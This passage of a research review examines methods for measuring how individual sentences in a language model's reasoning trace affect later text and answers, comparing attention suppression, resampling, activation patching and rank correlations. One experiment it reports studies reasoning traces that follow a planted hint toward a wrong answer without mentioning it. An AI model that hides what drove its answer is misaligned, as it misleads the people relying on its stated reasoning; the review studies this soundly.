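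Forcing an answer avoids this problem because it measures what the model writes, though only after cutting its reasoning short. The result still depends on how the researcher summarises it. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, gave models a stored trace either as their own thinking or as text in a new request, and asked for a short answer. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of questions, removing the whole trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both cases. But when the trace contradicted the evidence, the model followed the evidence 24% of the time if the trace was presented as its own thinking and 78% if it was in the request, a large difference in the trace's control over the answer that the accuracy drops did not show.

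Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out, because removing text can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Li, Shi and Li therefore also count how many answers change at all. Without the trace, 44.8% of Qwen3-4B's answers on the same question set changed.

Finally, the researcher can let the model write the rest of its reasoning with the ablation still active and check its answer. This takes the most computation, and it is the only one of these measurements that measures the same outcome as resampling. It may also show that a sentence matters a great deal when it seemed irrelevant to an immediate answer. In the experiment with the order status, changing only the status's own cache entries had no effect when Qwen3-8B decided immediately, but it produced the full change when the model reasoned first. Li attributes this to the model rereading the status as it reasons.

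### The procedure in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues combine attention suppression with next-token divergence. For a finished trace the procedure is:

1. Run the model over the trace and record its next-token distribution at every position.
2. Choose a sentence S_i and run the model again, blocking attention from all later tokens to S_i in all layers and heads.
3. At each later token t, compute D_t, the KL divergence between the two distributions.
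4. For each later sentence S_j, average the logarithms of these divergences over its n_j tokens:

effect(S_i → S_j) = (1/n_j) Σ_(t in S_j) ln D_t.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for every sentence gives one value for each pair. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs.

Taking logarithms before averaging has a considerable influence on the scores. Consider two later sentences of four tokens each, with invented divergences:

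| Token divergences | Ordinary average | Average of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 1.0 | 0.251 | −5.18 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.010 | −4.61 |

The first sentence scores far higher on the ordinary average, but the second scores higher on the average of logarithms. Taking logarithms keeps a single extreme token from dominating the score, but in a calculation a single token may be all that matters. If hiding a sentence changes only the predicted result, from 19 to 20, that change will barely affect the score. Very small divergences also pull the average of logarithms down strongly, although the difference between 0.000001 and 0.00001 has no practical meaning.

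In the base-16 trace, the method links sentence 12, where the model suggests checking for leading zeros, to sentence 43, where it reports 19 bits, and to sentence 66, where it attributes the discrepancy to leading zeros. The method also links sentence 32, where the model finishes computing 419,430, to sentence 46, where it decides to check its calculations, and to sentence 59, where it accepts the result. Sentence 13 has high counterfactual importance but isn't part of any link that Bogdan and colleagues single out, probably because masking it hides only the proposal and leaves the calculation in place.

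Both assumptions that Bogdan and colleagues make can fail. The first, that token logits capture a sentence's meaning, is doubtful because logits also reflect wording. If hiding a sentence makes "Therefore" more likely than "So", the divergence may be large although the meaning is the same. The divergence may also be small when the meaning would have changed, because the model is given the original tokens up to each position. Once the first digits of 419,430 are in place, for example, it can often complete the number by copying it from an earlier sentence.

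Bogdan and colleagues doubt the second assumption, that hiding a sentence doesn't make the model behave abnormally. They list as a limitation that suppression "effectively requires the model to process out-of-distribution information". During training, a token could always attend to the sentences before it, so some of the measured divergence may be a form of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

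Zhou and colleagues estimated that part by masking equally many tokens of an irrelevant, neutral note and measuring the effect of their real masks relative to this baseline. Bogdan and colleagues instead compared each suppressed run with a run in which nothing was hidden. They also applied suppression only to the Qwen model, although they repeated the resampling on a Llama model.

### Swapping activations in distilled R1 models

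In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the activations of a single reasoning token can change the answer. They used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 7 and 1.5 billion parameters.

The prompts came in pairs that differed in one detail and had opposite answers, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. OpenAI's o1 generated 200 pairs. After removing pairs whose answers were longer than one token and responses over the length limit, Zhang and colleagues had 59 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, 67 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 22 for the smallest. They gave the reasoning in both prompts the same closing phrase, which states the answer, and added padding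 to align the tokens. Then they replaced the residual stream at one token in one layer and measured the logits of the two candidate answers, A and B.

Their measure starts from the logit difference LD = logit(A) − logit(B). "Clean" refers to the prompt where A is correct and "corrupted" to the one where B is correct. The normalised effect is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

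which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it moves the corrupted run all the way to the clean result. The paper describes the direction of the swap inconsistently, but the formula and the plotted results correspond to copying from the clean run into the corrupted one.

In the pentagon and hexagon example, patching the token that states the answer in the reasoning raised this value to about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues consider that highly effective in flipping the answer, but 0.5 is borderline. If the clean difference is 4 and the corrupted one is −4, an effect of 0.5 brings the difference to zero, a tie between the two answers. The answer flips at 0.5 only if the model was less certain in the corrupted run than in the clean one. The result is still striking for a change to one token in one layer, because the rest of the corrupted prompt still supports the other answer.

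The effect of patching the reasoning token faded in the later layers, at about the same depth where patching the tokens just before the final answer began to have an effect. This suggests that attention in the middle layers carries the stated result from the reasoning to the answer. The pattern held across the other pairs and both versions of the closing phrase.

This experiment shows that a model can use a conclusion stated in its reasoning, but it provides little evidence about a sentence such as number 13, which contains no answer to copy. Patching also measures something different from ablation. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* that a successful patch shows that the transferred activations carry enough information to shift the result, but not that the model needs them. They tested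 whether it does by setting the outputs of the attention heads they had identified to zero.

### Why attention weights are not an ablation

Attention weights are an internal measure too. Bogdan and colleagues use them to find what they call receiver heads, meaning heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they average the weights between every pair of sentences and calculate how much attention each sentence gets from later ones, leaving out the nearest. They then compute the kurtosis of these values x, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

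kurtosis = average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴.

Kurtosis is high when a few values are far above the rest. Among 100 sentences, it would be about 98 if one sentence received all the attention and 1 if 50 shared it equally. The heads with the highest kurtosis are called receiver heads, and a sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from the top 16. A head's kurtosis is fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other.

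Calculating this score changes nothing in the model, so the score can't show what would happen without the sentence. The attention weight is only the factor a in the formula for suppression, a (m_R − m_S). A head can give a sentence 60% of its weight and still produce nearly the same output without it if the other sentences contain similar information.

The weights also depend on things unrelated to importance. A token's weights sum to one, so a token late in the trace has to spread its attention over more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. Tokens also attend more to nearby text, which raises those scores. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge both effects and correct for them only by leaving out the nearest sentences. The length of a passage also affects how much attention it receives. Zhang and colleagues found heads in the early layers that spread their attention almost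 evenly over all the text when the model wrote its answer. These heads seemed to focus on the reasoning because it was the longest part.

Receiver-head scores and counterfactual importance also differ for self-checking sentences. Receiver heads attend to these sentences a lot, but resampling them has little effect on the final answer. A model may well attend to a check that only confirmed a result it had already reached.

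Bogdan and colleagues ablated the receiver heads on 32 problems that the model solved 64.1% of the time on average. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy to 27.7% when they chose the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37.3% when they chose mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to show a difference between the two sets. Receiver heads thus seem to matter somewhat more than others, but disabling a head affects the whole trace, so this ablation doesn't give a score for any single sentence.

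## Why everything after the ablated sentence has to be generated again

Researchers usually measure an ablation on a finished trace, with all the later sentences left in place. This creates a mismatch with resampling that neither better code nor more rollouts can remove:

1. In resampling, the model rewrites everything after the sentence, so the result estimates the sentence's total effect on the answer.
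2. An ablation on fixed text keeps every later sentence, so it misses any influence that works by changing what the model goes on to write. It estimates a direct effect.
3. A sentence can have a large total effect and no direct effect, or the other way round.
4. The two measures can therefore disagree about a sentence even when both are free of error.

For a fair comparison, researchers also have to measure the total effect of the ablation, by having the model regenerate everything after the hidden sentence.

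Statisticians call the fixed-text quantity a natural direct effect. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) both apply this idea to whole reasoning chains. The second adds a hint to the prompt, holds the chain fixed, and records how the prediction changes. The direct effect of a single sentence is measured with the sentences after it held fixed instead. The effect is direct only in the sense that it doesn't pass through changes in the later wording. Attention suppression still recomputes the internal states of later tokens, so its result includes influence that passes through those states but excludes influence on which words the model generates.

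### A plan and the computation it leads to

Suppose that a planning sentence makes a key computation more likely. With the plan in place, 90% of rollouts contain the computation, and without it 30% do. The answer is right 95% of the time if the model writes the computation and 20% of the time if it doesn't, whether or not the plan is there. The share of right answers is then

with the plan: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875,

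without the plan: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.425.

The total effect is 0.875 − 0.425 = 0.45. This equals (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.95 − 0.20) because the plan affects the answer only by making the computation more likely.

If we hide the plan in a finished trace that also contains the computation, the answer is still right 95% of the time, the same as with the plan visible, because the computation is still there. The fixed-text effect is therefore 0. It would also be 0 in a trace that lacks the computation, where the answer is right 20% of the time whether or not we hide the plan.

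The fixed text does contain a sign of the plan's influence, but not at the answer. If the model decides at one point whether to start the computation, hiding the plan lowers the probability of starting it from 0.9 to 0.3. The divergence at that point is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.989 − 0.195 = 0.794.

After that point, hiding the plan has no further effect. Bogdan and colleagues' procedure averages logarithms, which gives little weight to a single large value like this one.

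We can add up the next-token divergences along each of many continuations that the model wrote with the sentence visible, then average the sums. By the chain rule for KL divergence, this average is the divergence between the two distributions over complete continuations. The answer is part of the continuation, so the divergence over answers can't be larger than this. In the example, the divergence over answers, taken in the same order, is 0.441, below the 0.794 found at the branching point.

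Fixed-text measurements can thus put an upper limit on the total effect, but the limit is usually too high to be useful. A divergence of only 0.001 per token adds up to 2.1 over 2,100 tokens. A fall from 90% right answers to 10% corresponds to a divergence of 1.76, so a limit of 2.1 would not rule it out. A single trace also provides only one sample of the sum.

### Influence carried by the text

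An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how much influence the written text can have. They gave a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often, and for each they picked one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then cut the trace after each sentence in turn, copied the part before the cut into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

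The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The sentences the model had written under the hint's influence still led it towards the hinted answer after the hint was removed. Someone who hid the hint only after the trace was complete would have missed this part of its effect.

The experiment doesn't show how large that part is. All 40 traces ended in the hinted answer, and copying most of a trace that argues for option B would presumably make B more likely even if no hint had influenced the trace.

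### Three lessons from a simulated agent

The same problem arises with AI agents, which carry out a task in steps such as searches and calls to other software. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, calculates the exact effects for an invented agent with four steps. A retrieval returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later tool call copies this value 90% of the time and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of these two values. The other two steps are coin flips that don't affect the outcome.

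The table shows a run in which the retrieval returned 1 and the tool call copied it, so the outcome was 1. In each case, Mahale resamples one step and reports the average change in the outcome.

| Step drawn again | Later steps held fixed | Later steps respond, with their original random draws | Later steps respond, with new random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin flip (no effect) | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
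| Retrieval | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second coin flip (no effect) | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Holding the later steps fixed captures only half of the retrieval's effect, because the other half passes through the tool call.

The last column shows that regeneration can also give a wrong value. The first coin flip has no influence, but it gets the same value as the retrieval because drawing it again with new randomness also draws the retrieval again, which lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.5. The error comes from comparing the new runs with the original outcome. Bogdan and colleagues' resampling score avoids it by comparing two sets of new rollouts, one of which keeps the sentence. An ablation study must likewise compare its ablated rollouts with unablated ones from the same point, not with the answer in the original trace.

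A total effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. Changing the retrieval then moves the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions, so the total effect is exactly zero even though the size of the direct effect is 0.25. The exact cancellation depends on the two halves having equal weight, and it disappeared at every other weight Mahale tried. Partial cancellation seems likely in real traces, where a sentence with a wrong result might pull the model toward a wrong answer but also prompt the check that corrects it.

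The third lesson is that the fixed steps are least plausible when the ablated sentence strongly determines what follows. When the new draw changes the retrieved value, the agent would make the original tool call only 10% of the time. If the tool call copied the retrieval 99% of the time, that figure would be 1%. Mahale recommends reporting the plausibility of the fixed steps next to every direct effect. With a language model, this requires no extra computation, since the forward pass with the sentence hidden already gives the probability of the later text.

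### Stated answers in the later text

Another weakness of reading the final answer off fixed text is that the later text often states the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how much this matters using GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted one third of each solution at a time by changing numbers and swapping operations, then had the model give its answer.

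With intact solutions, the model Qwen 2.5-3B was right 97% of the time. Corrupting the first or middle third of a solution did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third lowered it to 21%. Most of this drop depended on the answer line, so it is weak evidence that the model relied on the last reasoning steps. When Garcia removed only the answer line and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 76.

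A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. These are the percentages of right answers for the same model:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100 | 40 |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95 | 2 |

With a correct answer line, the model hardly needed correct reasoning. Qwen3-8B gave a similar pattern.

Garcia also ran the combination of correct reasoning and a wrong answer line on more models:

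| Model (billions of parameters) | Followed the wrong answer line |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 100% |
| Mistral (7) | 98% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (7) | 98% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 73% |
| Qwen3 (14) | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14) | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 1% |

The prompts were not identical across models, and prompt details changed the results. With a milder wording of the wrong-answer line, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 followed it 59% of the time instead of 100%. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, the same model followed it only 2% of the time, so the effect depends on the wrong answer being close to where the model replies.

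The models did rely on the reasoning while writing it. When Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B after the first step of its own solution, the model answered correctly 2% of the time, compared with 56% when it could finish. So steps that a model needs while generating a solution can be nearly irrelevant once it is reading a finished one.

The base-16 trace states "19 bits" in sentence 43 and again in sentences 69 and 70. If a researcher hides sentence 13 and forces an answer at the end, the model can copy the answer from those later sentences. A ranking based on this test would probably put sentences that state the answer at the top, although they have the lowest counterfactual importance of any sentence type.

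Garcia's results may not carry over fully to long reasoning traces. Most of the solutions were short and not written by the model under test, although the 3-billion-parameter model followed wrong answer lines about as often (69%) at the end of its own solutions. The experiments also corrupted text instead of hiding it, and the effect almost disappeared in the largest model. Bogdan and colleagues' most closely studied model has 14 billion parameters. At that size, the effect was still present but varied a lot between models.

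One remedy is to remove the statements of the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* deletes every step that can produce the right answer on its own, checks that the remaining steps still lead to it, and analyses only the shortest opening part of the trace that does so. Such edits can cause new problems. When one of Garcia's tests replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation", the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. Even a clean removal leaves the later calculations in place, so the result is still a direct effect. Regeneration needs no such edits, because the model writes its own statement of the answer in each rollout.

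### A protocol for regenerating the trace

For a sentence S_i, a measurement that matches resampling would work as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and the trace up to the end of S_i.
2. Block attention to S_i in all layers and heads from that point on, and keep it blocked until the final answer.
3. Sample as many rollouts as the behavioural score uses, for example 100, with the same temperature and the same limit on length.
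4. Compute the same divergence over final answers, in the same order, relative to rollouts in which S_i stays visible.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with a control span of equal length hidden instead of S_i.

If generation restarts right after the ablated sentence, no later token has stored any of the sentence's content, so deleting its cache entries works as well as blocking attention to them. Starting there also matters because the loss may have its largest effect on the very next step. *StepKV* (2026) removed whole earlier steps from an AI agent's cache while the agent kept working, and performance fell the most when the missing step was the one immediately before.

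The model predicts the first new token from the residual stream of the token before it, which is the last token of S_i, usually a full stop. That stream already contains information from the rest of S_i, so the ablated sentence could still determine how the next one begins. To prevent this, the researcher can recompute that stream with the rest of S_i hidden, or predict the first new token from the last token before S_i.

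Step 4 can create false agreement between the ablation score and the behavioural score. Both scores compare their rollouts with rollouts that keep S_i. If they use the same rollouts for this comparison, a chance excess of wrong answers among those rollouts changes both scores, and the scores will correlate even if nothing else connects them. Using a separate half of those rollouts for each score avoids the problem but makes both scores noisier.

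The control in step 5 shows how much the answers change when the model loses access to any set of about 29 tokens. An irrelevant sentence inserted into the trace would work as the control, much like the neutral note that Zhou and colleagues masked. A randomly chosen earlier sentence would be more typical of the trace, but the model would have to recompute the states of all tokens after it.

Rollouts that break down should count as a separate outcome. *KV-Rescue* (2026) describes how reasoning models can lapse into repetition or strings of unrelated punctuation, symbols and mixed scripts after losing a large part of their cache. Hiding one sentence disturbs the model far less, but if it does cause such failures, counting them as ordinary wrong answers would make the sentence look important for the wrong reason.

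### How close this comes to resampling

A complete mask that starts right after S_i has almost the same effect as leaving the sentence out. The tokens before S_i can't depend on it, because attention only reaches backwards. The new tokens can't attend to S_i or to anything that has attended to it. The model therefore works only from the question, S_1 to S_(i−1) and its own new text, just as it does when resampling cuts the trace before S_i. Apart from the first new token, the only difference is that the new text starts about 29 positions later. Zhou and colleagues found little change in accuracy when they closed gaps of this kind.

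The regenerated ablation score should therefore be close to the unfiltered resampling importance almost by construction. If the two match, we know the mask works but learn little about how the network uses the sentence. If they differ by more than chance, the likely causes are a faulty mask, a leak through the first token, or a model unusually sensitive to the gap.

Even with regeneration, ablation doesn't measure the same thing as counterfactual importance, because it hides the sentence instead of replacing it. The model can still write the hidden sentence again, and no filter removes the rollouts in which it does. In the earlier invented example, a regenerated ablation of sentence 13 should therefore give about 0.105, the unfiltered score, rather than 0.583.

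There is some indirect evidence that models rewrite what they can no longer read. *SkipKV* (2025) reports that reasoning models often write longer traces when part of their cache is missing, and suggests that they may be regenerating steps to recover the lost information.

The researcher can apply the same filter to the ablated rollouts, keeping only those in which the first new sentence differs in meaning from S_i. This would make the two scores comparable but leave fewer rollouts. It wouldn't help with a sentence that the model always writes at that point, because no rollouts would be left. Mahale makes a similar point about steps whose outcome is certain. Sampling such a step again changes nothing, so its score is zero even though its influence hasn't been measured.

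Internal ablations can give new information when they are narrower than a complete mask. A researcher could block attention to the sentence in only some layers or heads, or hide it only after the model has generated ten more sentences. No edit to the text has the same effect, so the behavioural score doesn't already determine the results. But these ablations can leave the network in a state that ordinary text never produces, so the control span matters most for them.

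### What it costs

At 100 rollouts per sentence, the behavioural score for a trace of 144 sentences takes about 30 million tokens. Regenerating the text after each ablation adds another 30 million, and doing the same for a control span for every sentence brings the total to about 90 million. All 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* would take around 1.8 billion tokens. The total could be higher if ablated traces run longer, as those in *SkipKV* often did.

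Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is how much computation it takes, and they suggest choosing more carefully which positions to resample. Comparing the two measures doesn't require ablating every sentence. With 24 sentences per trace, chosen from across the whole range of behavioural scores, the ablated rollouts would take about 5 million tokens.

### When fixed text is the better choice

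Fixed-text measurements have far less noise. Running the same trace through the same model gives the same divergences every time, apart from rounding. With rollouts, the share of right answers varies by chance. If the true share is 50% for each of two sets of 100 rollouts, the difference between their observed shares has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take 5,000 rollouts in each set. Im and colleagues held their model's responses fixed for a similar reason.

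Sharing random numbers between rollouts can remove some of this noise while still regenerating the text. The software chooses each token with a random number, and it can use the same sequence of random numbers for an ablated and an unablated rollout. Both rollouts then contain the same tokens until the ablation changes the probabilities enough to change a token. In a long trace, this is likely to happen at some point. If the chance of a different token is one in a thousand at each position, only about 14% of pairs are still identical after 2,000 tokens. Once two rollouts have different contexts, the shared random numbers help much less. Mahale adds that the method also depends on details of the software. For example, it works poorly if the sampler sorts the vocabulary by probability before choosing a token.

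Sometimes a researcher wants to know the direct effect. In the base-16 trace, for example, sentence 66 explains the discrepancy by leading zeros, which sentence 12 had already suspected. A researcher might ask whether sentence 66 depends on sentence 12 or whether the model reached the idea independently. Answering this requires both sentences to be in the text. If everything after sentence 12 were regenerated, sentence 66 might not exist in the new traces, and a search for similar sentences would only show whether the idea tends to come up again. Bogdan and colleagues use attention suppression for this purpose.

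### Head ablations that do regenerate

Some published ablations let the model write its whole trace with the intervention active, but they disable attention heads throughout the trace instead of hiding sentences, so they give no scores for individual sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, for example, disabling 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while disabling 512 comparison heads lowered it to 37.3%. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 16 responses for each of the 32 problems and counted a response as wrong if it reached 16,384 tokens without an answer. Excluding those unfinished responses gave 29% and 39%, so the difference isn't due to receiver-head ablation producing more of them.

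Disabling 512 comparison heads lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points, and disabling 512 receiver heads instead lowered it by only another 10. Most of the drop therefore came from disabling more than a quarter of the network's heads, regardless of which ones. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give the model many opportunities to correct errors and compensate for missing heads. A test that measured only the next token would not detect any such compensation.

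Dura and colleagues set the outputs of selected heads to zero at every token that Qwen2.5-0.5B generated. They prompted this small model, which has no special training for reasoning, to write out its steps. On 32 arithmetic word problems, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0% with the heads they had identified, and to 37.5% with randomly chosen heads. The contrast was weaker when they instead selected heads by how strongly the output responded to random activations, which lowered accuracy to 12.5%, or four correct answers. Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning, such as leaving out the phrase that introduces the answer or mixing in content from the example in the prompt.

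A small follow-up test on an online forum combined head ablation with counterfactual importance, using one mathematics problem, two distilled R1 models and 12 rollouts. Disabling the receiver heads roughly doubled the importance of planning sentences and reduced that of computations. Disabling random heads reduced the importance of every type except planning to nearly zero. With 12 rollouts, however, one rollout changes an answer's share by about 8 percentage points, and the filter for rewordings leaves even fewer rollouts, so the doubling could easily be due to chance.

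## What a rank correlation across sentences can and cannot establish

Spearman's rank correlation (rho) is a sensible first check of whether ablation and resampling agree. But rho can be low even when the two methods agree closely about the sentences that matter. A simple factor such as sentence length can also produce a high rho if it affects both scores.

### Calculating rho

To calculate rho, replace each score with its rank in its own list and take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the two sets of ranks:

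rho = cov(R_x, R_y) / (sd(R_x) × sd(R_y)),

where R_x and R_y are the ranks on the two measures. Sentences with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. Without such ties, the formula simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of sentences and d is the difference between a sentence's two ranks. A value of 1 means that both measures put the sentences in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are exactly opposite.

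In an invented trace of six sentences, each sentence has two scores, both in percentage points. The first is the change in the share of right answers under resampling, and the second is the change when the sentence is hidden and the later text stays in place.

| Sentence | Resampling | Rank | Ablation | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
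| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so rho = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. Of the 720 ways to order six sentences, 49 (about 7%) would give a value at least this high, so two unrelated measures could produce it by chance. High values are less likely to arise by chance in longer traces, because the standard error of rho for unrelated measures is about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.08 for 144 independent sentences.

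### The correlations in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues calculated rho separately for each of their 20 traces and averaged the results:

| Measures compared | Mean rho | 95% interval | Traces with positive rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention suppression and resampling, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 19 of 20 |
| The same, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 | not given |
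| Receiver-head score and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 18 of 20 |
| Receiver-head score and attention suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 | not given |

The first two rows compare scores for pairs of sentences. The last two compare one score per sentence, namely its average effect on sentences at least five positions later and the attention it gets from the 64 heads with the highest kurtosis.

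The agreement is weak, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, 19 or more of the 20 traces would be positive about twice in 100,000 tries. That calculation slightly overstates the evidence because it treats the traces as independent, when they come in pairs from ten problems. The correlation also varies a lot between traces. If the interval in the first row is the usual one for a mean, the standard deviation between traces is about 0.16, so values near zero and near 0.4 would both be fairly common.

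Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, since the measures capture partly different kinds of influence (direct versus total effects) and the resampling scores are noisy. They suggest that the correlation is higher for nearby sentences because resampling comes closer to measuring a direct effect when little text separates them. That is plausible, but in a trace of 144 sentences, only 566 of the 10,296 pairs are that close (fewer than five sentences apart).

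The two internal measures, suppression and receiver-head scores, have a correlation of 0.19 with each other, which is no higher than either one's correlation with resampling. If the main obstacle to agreement were the difference between internal and behavioural measurement, we would expect the two internal measures to agree more closely.

The sign of the resampling score may also lower the agreement, because suppression gives a high score to any large change, in either direction. In the page-counting problem, the sentence that totals the 4s makes a later recheck less likely. With signed scores, this pair would rank near the bottom under resampling, even if suppression ranked it near the top. Bogdan and colleagues used absolute values for the comparison with receiver heads. If they used signed values for the sentence pairs, the correlation of 0.20 probably understates the agreement.

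### No published test on the final answer

All four correlations concern a sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the final answer, so none uses counterfactual importance, the score on which sentence 13 stood out in the base-16 trace. As of October 2026, no published study appears to correlate a sentence's counterfactual importance with the effect that ablating it has on the final answer.

The legal-reasoning replication by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz comes closest in one respect, because its behavioural score is based on the verdict. The average attention a sentence received had a Pearson correlation of 0.23 with that score. Recent sentences got a lot of attention whether or not they mattered, and most of the important sentences got less than average. But attention weights aren't an ablation, and the replication was a five-day project. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz say the correlation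 may be weak only because they had too little data.

They also hid sentences, but in an 8-billion-parameter model, and they ran the resampling in a 70-billion-parameter one, so they couldn't correlate the results. They looked through a few cases by eye and saw very little overlap between the sentences that scored high on different measures. They contrast this with a "high correlation" in *Thought Anchors*, but the published value is 0.20, which is low enough that one would expect to see little overlap by eye.

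Wei and colleagues also test the suppression scores with perturbation curves, which typically track how much a model's output changes as researchers remove pieces of text in order of their scores. On GSM8K, their own deletion method did better than suppression by up to 15% to 30%, depending on the model. This test compares two rankings computed on fixed text and involves no resampling. *KisMATH* (2025) does measure the effect on the answer, and finds that suppressing attention to the steps along a reasoning path makes the model less certain of it. But it suppresses whole paths, so the result doesn't rank individual sentences.

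Low correlations are common when researchers check internal measures against interventions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares three measures of overlap between internal concepts with a causal change in probability. Across five models and three sets of questions, the average rho ranged from 0.00 to 0.22. *reward-lens* (2026) studies reward models, which score answers during training. It ranks 64 network components by how much each contributes to the score and by how much disturbing its activations changes the score. Of six correlations, three were negative and none was above 0.3. The late components that contributed most had almost no effect when disturbed.

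### What an ordering is good for

A positive rho shows that one measure orders the sentences better than chance would. To get a feeling for how much better, suppose the two scores follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling. Then rho translates into two more concrete numbers:

| rho | Chance that both measures agree which of two sentences matters more | Share of the top fifth on one measure that is also in the top fifth on the other |
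|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 57% | 29% |
| 0.34 | 62% | 36% |
| 0.68 | 75% | 56% |

The most practical use of an internal measure is to decide where to run rollouts, and only the ranking matters for that. For this reason, *TRACE* (2026), a method for distributing rollouts when training AI agents, reports Spearman's rho for its difficulty predictions.

With a rho of 0.20, though, the savings would be small. If a researcher ranked 144 sentences by an internal measure and resampled only the top 29, those would include about 8 of the 29 most important sentences, compared with 6 if picked at random. With a rho of 0.68, the top 29 would include about 16, which could be useful if the aim is to find some of the important sentences rather than all of them.

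### Equal ranks with unequal effects

In the six-sentence example, the ablation effects are far smaller than the resampling effects. Dividing every ablation effect by 100 would leave rho at 0.71, so rho doesn't measure whether the two kinds of effect are similar in size.

Unlike a rank correlation, a regression slope can show whether the two effects are similar in size. In the example, a straight line fitted to predict the ablation effect from the resampling effect has a slope of 0.013. If one sentence moves the answers by 10 points more than another under resampling, the line predicts a difference of only 0.13 points under ablation. If the effects were equal, the slope would be 1 and the line would pass through zero. The slope is only meaningful if both measures use the same outcome and units, which rules out the suppression scores in *Thought Anchors*.

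An appendix to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* gives a real example of high correlations alongside negligible effects. It applies four interventions to one step at a time:

- deleting the step
- replacing it with filler such as "Let me think..."
- replacing it with a paraphrase
- replacing its activations with their average over ten unrelated contexts

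The outcomes of the four interventions were highly correlated, even though the interventions rarely affected whether the model reached the right answer. The paper also measured how far each intervention shifted the activations of later steps. Again, the same steps caused large shifts under all four interventions, although deletion and filler generally caused larger shifts than the other two.

This example also shows why agreement doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Deleting a step removes its meaning, while paraphrasing it changes only the words. If both interventions rank the steps in much the same order, that order can't depend only on what the steps contribute to the argument. It may partly reflect how long a step is, or how much text comes after it.

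A correlation also doesn't show that either measure is right, because both can be wrong in the same way. For example, a removed idea may return later in the trace, which is the problem Macar and colleagues tried to fix with counterfactual++ importance. Ordinary counterfactual importance and a fully regenerated ablation would then agree, but both would underestimate the sentence's importance.

Bogdan and colleagues use their correlation first to check attention suppression against resampling and then as support for resampling. A rho of 0.20 is some evidence that both measures reflect something real, but it leaves most of the variation in each unexplained and doesn't show which one is wrong when they disagree.

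### How much noise lowers the correlation

Many sentences probably have effects well below 0.07, the approximate standard error of a difference in answer rates at 100 rollouts per set. For a true effect of 0.03 to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to fall to 0.015, which takes

0.5 / 0.015² ≈ 2,200

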